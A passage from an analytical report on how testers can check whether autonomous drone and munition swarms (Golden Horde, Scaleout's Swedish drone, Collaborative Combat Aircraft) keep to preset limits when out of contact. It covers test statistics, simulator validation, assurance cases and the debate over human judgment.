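The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that DARPA had in mind, and the White Force Network scaled the virtual threats to match. This scaling didn't reproduce every problem of faster flight. During a one-second delay in its position data, a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 25 metres, while one flying ten times as fast covers 250 metres, which is half the hospital's margin. Most of the aircraft were also simulated, including 24 of the 30 in the largest 2018 set-up. Virtual aircraft can be used to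 test how software divides work in a large team, but they don't face real wind or radio interference.

DARPA planned to hand CODE to Naval Air Systems Command in 2019. DARPA's OFFSET program held six field experiments between 2017 and 2021. *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (DARPA, 2021) describes the last one, at Fort Campbell, which used swarms of air and ground robots meant to help small infantry units in cities. OFFSET focused on how robots collaborate and how people work with a swarm. Both matter for a team that loses contact, but a swarm that does well on both can still exceed its authority.

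### Golden Horde's bombs

Golden Horde, a US Air Force program, tested teamwork between real weapons. Engineers gave small glide bombs a radio, a seeker that detects GPS jammers, and a processor loaded with "plays". Each play is a predefined behaviour that the group can turn on or off under certain conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory compares them to plays in American football (AFRL, 2021). A mission planner also loads rules of engagement, which in this program means constraints for the mission.

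| Flight | Bombs | What was new | Reported result | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2 | Choosing targets together under preloaded rules | The bombs chose the right targets but hit a failsafe location | Would they leave a valuable but forbidden target alone? |
| 19 February 2021 | 4 | A pop-up target and timed strikes | The bombs divided several targets between them and hit them on a shared schedule | Could they still divide targets after a split? |
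| 25 May 2021 | 6 | A ground station, a target update in flight, and two bombs timed to hit one location | The program met all three objectives | Would they spare a target that a human withdrew? |

In December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which established communication with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Under their rules, they passed over the jammer as a lower-priority target and together selected the two highest-priority targets. But an improper software load kept their target selections from reaching the navigation system, so both bombs hit the failsafe location instead.

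Passing over the jammer was the correct decision, but it is weak evidence of restraint. TWZ's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* explains that the jammer was one of several potential targets on the range. The rules ranked it below other targets rather than forbidding an attack on it. With two bombs and two higher-ranked targets, the rules gave neither bomb a reason to attack the jammer. A harder test would put the most valuable target inside a no-strike area.

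The flight is also a good example of why testers need to compare decisions with effects, which did not match in either attack. A tester would have recorded two correct attacks from the bombs' decisions alone, but might have concluded from the impact points alone that the bombs had failed to find any targets.

In *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, Scott calls the result a partial success and writes that the system selects only from set plays and "cannot violate" its rules of engagement. This may well be true of the software that picks the plays, but the December flight showed that a bomb can act on something other than that software's choice. Suppose the navigation system starts with a launcher's coordinates, and the rules then remove that launcher as a target because a bus has stopped beside it. If the same fault keeps the change from reaching the navigation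 system, the bomb will still hit the launcher.

The rules also can't correct a recognition error, such as an ambulance labelled as a radar truck. A tester should therefore treat "cannot violate" as a claim about one component and check the whole weapon, including the exact software loaded on it, before and during flight.

Before the February flight, the team fixed the fault and checked the new software in simulations that included real weapon hardware. AFRL (2021) reports that in the flight the four bombs identified a pop-up target, followed their rules, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them on a shared schedule, without real-time human intervention. This was better evidence of how a team behaves than two bombs hitting a failsafe point, because dividing targets is a group task.

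The bombs relied on communicating with one another to divide the targets. If a radio failure had split the four bombs into two pairs, each pair might have picked the same two most valuable targets, because both had the same software and target list. The team would then have hit those targets twice and missed the rest. That would also have broken a group limit if the rules allowed only one bomb per target. AFRL doesn't report a split on any of the three flights.

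On the May flight, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. A ground station sent the bombs an update that directed them to a new high-priority target (AFRL, 2021). Two bombs made a timed attack on a single location, and two others made a synchronised attack on two targets.

The May flight's update added a target, which shows that a human can extend a team's authority after release if the message arrives. Missing a message that withdraws authority is more dangerous than missing one that adds a target, so a natural next step would be to test withdrawals that reach only some of the bombs.

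Only the May flight had a ground station in the bombs' radio network. In December and February the network linked only the bombs, so they apparently had no operator from the moment of release. That resembles being out of contact, but it doesn't test losing contact partway through a mission, when a drone may be waiting for an answer or may have received only half of an order.

AFRL classes the weapons as semi-autonomous because they follow preset rules and use only approved plays. Under Directive 3000.09, the classification depends on who selects the target. AFRL's label would fit if planners had chosen the particular targets on the range beforehand. The label is harder to apply to a pop-up target, and AFRL doesn't specify whether the bombs attacked the one in February or whether a human had approved it. TWZ suggests the technology could eventually let operators launch weapons into a general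 area without identifying a specific target in advance, which would probably make the weapons autonomous.

The three announcements include neither the rules of engagement nor any count of breaches or needless aborts, so outsiders can't check AFRL's claim that the bombs followed the rules or judge how demanding those rules were.

AFRL cancelled further flights that would have included decoys and moved to a simulation environment called the Colosseum. Underwood and Lawlor's *Networked Munitions Take Flight* links the change to an order from the Air Force's acquisition chief to adopt digital methods. The next phase was also to use drones as stand-ins for bombs. This could help with testing obedience, because a drone, unlike a bomb, can fly the same scenario repeatedly, with and without contact.

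### One operator and several vehicles

Several trials in 2026 used newer software, but people could still reach the vehicles:

| Trial | Decisions shared between vehicles | Contact with people | Who chose or approved the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strike drones, Florida, January | Formation and staying out of one another's way | One operator controlled the group | The operator |
| One strike drone, Sweden, January | None | The link stayed up, with a pilot on standby | The drone, within limits that people had set |
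| Four ground vehicles, Kentucky, October | Movement and search | One operator supervised the group | The operator |

*Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that on 13 January three armed drones under a single operator hit three separate targets at the same time on a Florida range. The account comes from Auterion, which made the control software. The test was tied to a Pentagon program called Swarm Forge. According to Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of lethal force. The software handled navigation, formation and the final approach, and kept the drones out of one another's way.

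If the operator assigned each drone its own target, three drones could hit three targets without making any joint choice, but if the operator gave the targets to the group, the software had to divide them. Either way, the operator needed a link at least until authorising the attack. Testers could learn more by cutting the link a few seconds after that authorisation and driving a civilian vehicle up to one of the targets.

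The ground vehicles in Kentucky seem to have made more decisions as a team. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes the demonstration at Fort Knox on 15 October. One vehicle, guided by satellite imagery, climbed a hill while three others waited. Halfway up, it spotted a possible target and stopped. Two others moved forward to support it, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. A human operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone.

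If software made the two supporting vehicles advance, that was a team decision, because one vehicle's discovery changed what the others did. The operator kept the authority to attack and "has to approve any type of engagement", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. Such a clear rule would be easy to test out of contact, since testers could cut the operator's link just after a vehicle finds a target. The vehicles might continue to search, but they should not launch anything.

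Their movements need testing too. If both supporting vehicles had left a road the order required the team to guard, the team would have broken a group limit without firing.

The organisers had other aims. US European Command had asked for the demonstration to explore whether such vehicles could go ahead of troops and find enemy forces. DARPA's deputy program manager told Campbell and Slayton that the team wanted to learn how useful the technology might be and what the technical challenges were. The vehicles came from RACER, a program that developed off-road driving. DARPA says RACER's software anticipates what is likely to happen next, even with incomplete information. This could help a vehicle stay on a permitted route, but a vehicle can drive well without any information about which targets a human has approved.

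*US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports on a live-fire demonstration that the US Army held in Germany in November to help it evaluate options for future formations. The demonstration combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems. Coordinated strikes can provide evidence about team decisions only if the drones divide the targets among themselves, and not if people time the attacks of drones that they control separately.

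### The Swedish drone that chose its target

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a snowy test range at Karlskoga in Sweden. It found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which relays a TechRadar report, people defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by but did not take over.

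The AI came from the Swedish company Scaleout, whose *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) opens with a drone on a mission with no operator in the loop and no network connection. According to InternetUA, however, the link stayed up throughout the exercise. The flight is therefore good evidence that the drone could choose and pursue a target without using a link. It couldn't show what the software does when a link fails, such as whether it applies the right limits afterwards or freezes while waiting for a reply.

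One limit was the area in which the drone was permitted to strike. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) notes that the drone relied on a map that a human had drawn. Hitting a vehicle inside the permitted area is equally consistent with a drone that obeys the map and one that ignores it but happens to rank that vehicle highest. Testers could tell these apart by putting a more valuable target just outside the area.

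Scaleout's software gives every detected object a weighted score and passes on the highest-scoring one as the target. One object will rank highest even if all of them are off limits, so the drone also needs a separate check on what it may attack. The weighting could also let an object's high value outweigh low confidence in its identity. Suppose the score is value multiplied by confidence. A possible radar vehicle with a value of 10 and a confidence of 40% would score 4, while a supply truck with a value of 3 and a confidence of 100% would score 3. The drone would target the possible radar vehicle, which might be an ambulance.

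If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit once it detects the target again with enough confidence. This behavior makes sense in fog, which was heavy at Karlskoga. But the behavior would conflict with an approval that lapses after 20 seconds without tracking, like the one for the launchers at the quarry.

In the field tests, Scaleout estimated the positions of targets to within one or two metres and processed images with a delay of about 30 milliseconds. Knowing positions this accurately would help a drone respect the hospital margin. The company gives no comparable figures for how well the drone kept to its limits, such as how often a forbidden object ranked first or how close the drone came to the edge of its area.

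Some basic facts are also uncertain. Scaleout lists its target types as missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, and an armoured engineering vehicle is none of these. It may have stood in for one of them, but a tester would need to know, because approval to attack radar vehicles wouldn't cover an engineering vehicle. Scaleout names the aircraft as the Airolit S1, while InternetUA names it as BAE Systems' ALMA, so the two accounts may not describe exactly the same set-up. InternetUA adds that BAE's press release about the event didn't mention the strike.

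Scaleout tested the full system on a single aircraft and describes coordination between several aircraft as the next step. Its software already lets drones share their sightings over a radio link and store them when there is no link. Late updates are acceptable for a map of sightings, since an old position is usually better than none, but they are not acceptable for a shared count of weapons.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

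The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet drones designed to fly with crewed fighters. People in the program often use "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" to describe how the aircraft fly, which has little to do with who selects their targets.

*Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) describes the company's plan for the first flight of its YFQ-44A. The aircraft would take off and land at the push of a button and follow a preplanned route while people oversaw it from the ground. General Atomics had already made the first flight of its YFQ-42A by remote control, to collect better data and reduce risk. *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a third aircraft later flew without a pilot's control. None of these flights requires the aircraft to have any authority to attack.

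The drones have also started to fire missiles. *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers the first launch of an AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, by one of these aircraft in July. At the end of the year, a YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Engineers need to know that the aircraft can release a missile properly, but a test of obedience would also need situations in which it should not fire.

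Work with crewed fighters was at an early stage in September 2026. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reports that the YFQ-44A had flown beside F-35s while Anduril worked towards a true teaming demonstration. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, reports that the YFQ-42A had also flown with fighters, but that the actual teaming trials were still to come. These flights did not necessarily test teaming, since two aircraft can fly side by side without either one's decisions affecting the other's.

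*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A in flight in October. The pilot had to be in contact with the drone to direct it, so the flight tested control over a working link. The same pair of aircraft could fly a lost-link test in which the pilot assigns a task and then withdraws one of the targets, while testers block the link just before or just after the withdrawal reaches the drone.

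A larger exercise would offer more chances to test groups of drones. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes plans for the drones to join Emerald Flag and work with crewed aircraft. An exercise like this would produce evidence about group limits only if at least two drones shared an allowance, such as three missiles between them, and were out of contact with both the pilot and each other for a period.

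### Evidence from Ukraine

Investigators studying drones used in war often have only wreckage to examine, rather than results from a controlled test. On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, relaying The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators studied this wreck and others and concluded that Russia lets AI choose the final target. They believe people program the drone with an approximate destination, where the software recognises objects such as propane tanks and steers towards them without a pilot.

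If the investigators are right, people chose a place and a type of object. Under the US definition, a type of object isn't a specific target group, so the drone would count as an autonomous weapon. InternetUA notes that an earlier weapon, Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can also find and attack radar transmitters by itself.

The Nvidia chips in the drone's wreckage are the best evidence yet that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at CSIS. But the chips don't show whether the AI was in control when the drone hit the wall. To judge whether the drone broke a limit, investigators would need its orders and a log of its decisions, and would have to rule out damage or a navigation fault.

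That case involved the choices of one drone, and even an attack by many drones may not involve team decisions. In Operation Spiderweb, for example, each drone could continue alone after losing its signal. Such drones act as a team only if one drone's choice affects another's.

The pattern of hits can be a clue to whether an attack was coordinated. If ten drones attack ten parked aircraft and each picks one at random without communicating, the chance that they hit ten different aircraft is about 1 in 2,800. Investigators who found that pattern could be fairly confident that the attack was coordinated, but the operators might have done this themselves by assigning an aircraft to each drone before the link failed.

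## How much a clean test record proves

Even if DARPA's four Tigershark runs in February 2019 had all been free of breaches, a team that breaks a limit on half its missions could have produced that record.

If a team has a breach on a fraction p of its missions, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is `(1 − p)^n`. At a breach rate of 53%, four clean runs would happen about 5% of the time. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would make their result less likely than that. To find the highest rate they can't rule out, they set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

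`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

If a drone team completes four test runs without a breach, the 95% upper confidence bound on its breach rate is still about half of its missions. That bound is not the team's likely breach rate, since four clean runs fit a rate of 1% better than a rate of 50%. Four runs are too few to tell a good team from a terrible one.

| Breach rate to rule out | Runs needed with no breach | Runs needed with one breach |
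|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

*Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army report for statisticians, works through the first row and supplies code for other cases. For more than about 30 clean runs, 3/n approximates the bound well.

Testers have to fix the number of runs in advance. A team with a true breach rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of completing 59 runs without a breach. If its developers may start a new series after every breach, and their repairs don't lower that rate, the chance of at least one clean series in ten attempts is 39%. A test report should therefore include the abandoned series.

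### Which runs count

In the 40-run trial described earlier, a loaded launcher stood just outside the box in 12 runs. If the team had left it alone every time, the upper bound on the rate of that breach would be 22%. Using all 40 runs would give 7%, which is too low because the team had no chance to commit that breach in the other 28.

The 22% bound per opportunity is safer to rely on than a bound per mission. If only one real mission in ten has a launcher just outside the box, the bound per mission is 2.2%. But the enemy has some control over that frequency, and could park a decoy outside every box to make the team waste its weapons.

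Collins's method also assumes that every run has the same chance of a breach. Forty runs in desert sunshine are weak evidence about how the drones will behave in fog. If testers choose hard cases, a clean record is more impressive, but the bound then applies to that mix of hard cases, not to ordinary missions.

### Six drones are not six separate tests

If each of six drones has a 1% chance of breaking its own limits on a mission, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

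`1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 5.9%`

Drones with the same software and map may not fail independently. In the extreme case, they all fail in the same situations. The chance of a breach is then only 1% per mission, but a breach could land six weapons near the hospital instead of one.

Shared faults make backups less useful. Two drones watching a hospital gate might each have a 1% chance of missing an ambulance. If they fail independently, both will miss about one ambulance in 10,000. If the misses come from a fault in their shared image recognition, both may miss one in 100.

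If six drones fly ten missions without a breach and each drone behaves independently, testers have 60 clean tests, which would put the breach rate per drone below 5%. If the drones always behave alike, testers have only ten clean tests, and the upper bound is 26%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, but nobody knows where, so testers should count missions rather than individual drones.

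The calculation can fail completely for group limits. In the earlier ridge example, each drone's breach rate is zero, yet the team could exceed its limit of four weapons on every mission of this kind. Only tests of the whole team, or a proof about it, can rule that out.

### What simulation can add

At five missions a day, 299 runs take 60 days of flying. A computer might simulate 10,000 missions overnight, and if all of them were clean, the bound would be 0.03%. But that bound applies to the simulated team. For the real team:

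`real breach rate ≤ simulated breach rate + rate of breaches the simulation misses`

Only flights can measure how often the simulator misses a breach. If testers fly 59 missions and simulate the same 59, and find no breaches in either, the simulator could still miss breaches on up to 5% of missions. The upper limit on the total breach rate is then slightly above 5%, which is no better than the flights alone would give. To claim a lower rate, testers have to assume that the simulator is more accurate than the flights have shown.

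Simulation is much better at finding faults, which testers can then confirm in flight, than at proving their absence. It can also make an estimate of average performance more precise. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms that pick up objects. They ran a few trials both in reality and in simulation, used the differences to correct the simulator's bias, and applied the correction to a much larger set of simulations. Suppose a drone team needlessly aborts 10% of attacks in thousands of simulated runs. In 60 runs carried out both ways, it needlessly aborts 6 attacks in simulation and 9 in reality. Adding the difference of 3 in 60, or 5 percentage points, to the original 10% gives an estimate of 15% for the real team.

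The method modestly reduced the number of physical trials needed. In one experiment with 60 paired trials, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the reduction was a little over 25%. In another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. In a third, the correlation was about zero and there was no reduction. The researchers scaled up to 50,000 simulated runs, but their main method stopped improving at about 5,000 because the gap between simulation and reality limited further gains.

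*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach for robots that handle objects, because small numbers of physical trials give unreliable averages. Both papers use physical trials chosen at random from the full set of situations. Testers who mainly fly the hardest cases would need a separate random sample to use this method.

### Checking the simulator against flights

A simulator can correctly predict whether drones will breach a limit even when its assumptions are wrong, so testers should compare simulated distances and times with real ones, as well as breaches. Suppose drones attack a launcher 540 metres from the hospital, 40 metres outside the 500-metre margin. The simulator assumes that the weapons scatter towards or away from the hospital with a standard deviation of 12 metres, which would put about one in 2,300 inside the margin. If the real figure is 25 metres, about one in 18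 would land inside. There would still be about a one-in-three chance that all the weapons in 20 real attacks, with one weapon each, would land outside the margin, making the simulator look accurate. Measuring where those 20 weapons landed would very probably reveal the difference.

Official US guidance supports this kind of comparison. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, recommends rigorous statistical comparisons of live and simulated results, and recommends that testers discuss the limitations of all results, especially for conditions without live data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, recommends planning flights and simulations together to produce the data for such comparisons. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.102* (2024) sets procedures for accrediting simulations that are critical to operational tests.

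The swarm experiments in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* are a good example of what a comparison can reveal. Five robots moved carriers around a mock cloakroom. They were supposed to stay out of a red zone at the fire exit, and no more than one at a time was to enter the amber zone around it. The detailed simulator ran the same code as the robots, and an array of cameras tracked the real ones independently. These are the average times per 200-second trial:

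| Situation | Detailed simulation (10 trials) | Real robots (5 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |

The simulator correctly predicted that the swarm would break both limits, but it underestimated for how long, by a factor of four for the group limit and 1.6 for the other. Five trials are too few to show a general pattern, but a larger error is plausible when the result depends on where several robots are at once. The cameras also lost sight of robots under carriers, once for almost 23 seconds, so even the independent record had gaps.

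### Building an assurance case

No single kind of evidence is enough, so engineers combine several in an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build one for a robot swarm. It notes that existing robot safety standards cover individual robots but not behaviour that emerges from the swarm.

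The process has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, designing the swarm's behaviour, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. The requirements apply to the whole swarm and cover normal operation, operation with faults, and the worst acceptable case. For example, the cloakroom swarm should have fewer than one high-impact collision in a day without faults, and fewer than two in a day with them. If 10% of the robots lose all communication, such collisions should increase by less than 0.1%. A drone team would need a stricter version of that last requirement, because all its drones may lose contact at once.

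For the limit of four weapons, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The shares loaded before take-off add up to four | A check of all six drones | Someone swaps a drone after the check |
| No drone releases more weapons than its share allows | A proof about the release software, plus flights | A restart reloads a share that the drone has already used |
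| Sending a share to another drone never creates an extra one | A proof about transfers, plus tests that cut the radio midway | One drone has an older version of the software |

The proofs cover every possible split, including those that testers never fly, so testers can concentrate on the proofs' assumptions. They could restart a drone's computer once a minute in a hangar, which would give 3,000 restarts in 50 hours. If none restored a used share, the bound would be 0.1%. Getting the same bound from team flights, at five a day, would take nearly two years. The hospital margin is harder to verify because it depends on navigation and image recognition, for which engineers rarely have such proofs.

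An assurance case can be persuasive and still be wrong, especially if the people who write it want the system approved. This is why the third column is useful, and why someone outside the project should fill it in. Abeywickrama and colleagues also have engineers keep a log of expected differences between testing and reality. Their process still lacks a complete worked example and doesn't cover robots that adapt through machine learning.

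### Retesting after a change

The evidence in an assurance case applies to the version that engineers tested. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of any changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. For software, this testing has to identify any new operating states (descriptions of the system's status, such as "searching with no radio contact"). The operational testing office can then order further tests of each new or revised state. If a change affects how the system can move between states, the whole system may need new operational tests.

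Suppose an update lets a drone that has lost contact resume attacking after it has started to fly home. The drone could already do both, but it couldn't switch from flying home to attacking. Now it could turn around and attack after its approval has expired, so testing each behavior separately wouldn't be enough.

The rule is harder to apply to a team. If the "system" is the whole team, its state includes which drones can reach one another. Six drones can be split into connected groups in 203 ways, and seven drones in 877. If the system is a single drone, adding a seventh drone to the team may create no new state, even though it could change how the team divides its weapons.

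Mixed software versions cause a similar problem. During an update, anywhere from none to all six drones may have the new version, which gives seven combinations even if the drones are otherwise identical. Flying 59 clean missions with each combination would take 413 missions. If developers release an update every two weeks and the range can host 50 missions in that time, testers can't complete even one set of 59 before the software changes again.

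Retraining a neural network can also change a drone's behaviour without adding any state or route. The drone still searches, tracks and attacks, but it may now mistake a certain kind of ambulance for a radar truck. The general requirement to test changes still applies, but testers couldn't tell from a list of new states that they should check how the drone classifies ambulances.

Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, the directive requires evidence that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, so banning frequent updates isn't an attractive answer. It would be better to keep the checker that enforces the limits separate from the planner and change it as rarely as possible. Developers could then update the planner often while much of the evidence about the checker remained valid. Commanders could also refuse to send out teams with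 mixed software versions, and let a new drone join only if testers have covered that size and type of team.

### Are limits set in advance enough?

Even with excellent evidence that a team obeys its limits, people disagree about whether it should be allowed to attack while out of contact.

Some people regard the limits themselves as an exercise of human judgment. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy after a lost link as a fail-safe that lets people plan for jamming in line with the mission's goals, ethics and international law. It also points out that weapons that choose targets within preset limits, such as anti-radar missiles, are not new. The Pentagon's directive reflects a similar view, and specifies that minimizing failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets". An enemy could easily disable a team that stops whenever it loses contact. If the launchers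 at the quarry then fired on the convoy, holding back would also have led to deaths.

Others object that approval given in advance can't account for what happens later. Families may shelter beside a launcher, or its crew may try to surrender. A commander who knew this would call off the attack, but the drone team can respond only if someone foresaw the situation and the drones can recognise it. These critics conclude that authority over force requires a live link, or at least much narrower bounds. Just Security's argument about the scattered tanks is a version of this view.

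Wood and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, among others, for concerns about autonomous weapons' reliability, predictability and mistaken attacks. They cite the legal scholar Michael Schmitt for a response to some of these concerns. They take their definition of an autonomous weapon partly from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under that definition, as under the Pentagon's, setting limits in advance doesn't by itself stop a weapon from counting as autonomous.

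Wood and colleagues think a single weapon with limited autonomy mostly raises problems of reliability, predictability and mistakes, which testers can investigate. They are more cautious about swarms. They ask what armed drones do after losing the swarm or its leader, and warn that a swarm's reasoning may be too alien for people to supervise or to review afterwards. Their case for limits set in advance is therefore weaker for a team than for a single drone.

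A live link doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms mainly in disaster response, argues that a human in the loop is not enough, because an operator may keep formal responsibility but have no practical chance to question or interrupt the system. Longo also criticises organisations that try to secure responsibility through logs, reviews and formal authorisations instead of open-ended judgment. That criticism applies equally to a carelessly signed list of limits and to an operator who approves every request in two seconds.

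To estimate how many mistakes a working link prevents, testers could have the commander watch each trial live, with no way to contact the drones, and record every time they would have ordered a stop. Suppose the team makes 150 simulated attacks while out of contact and the commander would have stopped 6 of them, or 4%. Testers could compare that with the share of mistaken attacks when the same commander has a working link. If that share is also about 4%, the link isn't preventing many mistakes. If it is close to zero, the case for requiring a link is much stronger.

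Evidence could also help to set the bounds. Staff could review surveillance video from past operations and count how often something that should have stopped an attack happened near a target. If this happened at random, once every five hours on average, the chance of it happening would be 12% during an approval lasting 40 minutes, but less than 2% during one lasting five minutes. Trials could then measure how many permitted attacks the team would lose with the shorter approval. A test range can't show how often such events happen in real operations, because the civilians there are actors following a script.

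No trial can establish what rate of mistaken attacks is acceptable, or whether a decision made at 14:00 counts as human judgment about a person who arrives at 14:30. Someone who believes a human must decide on each attack as it happens would still object to a team that had flown 299 missions without a breach.
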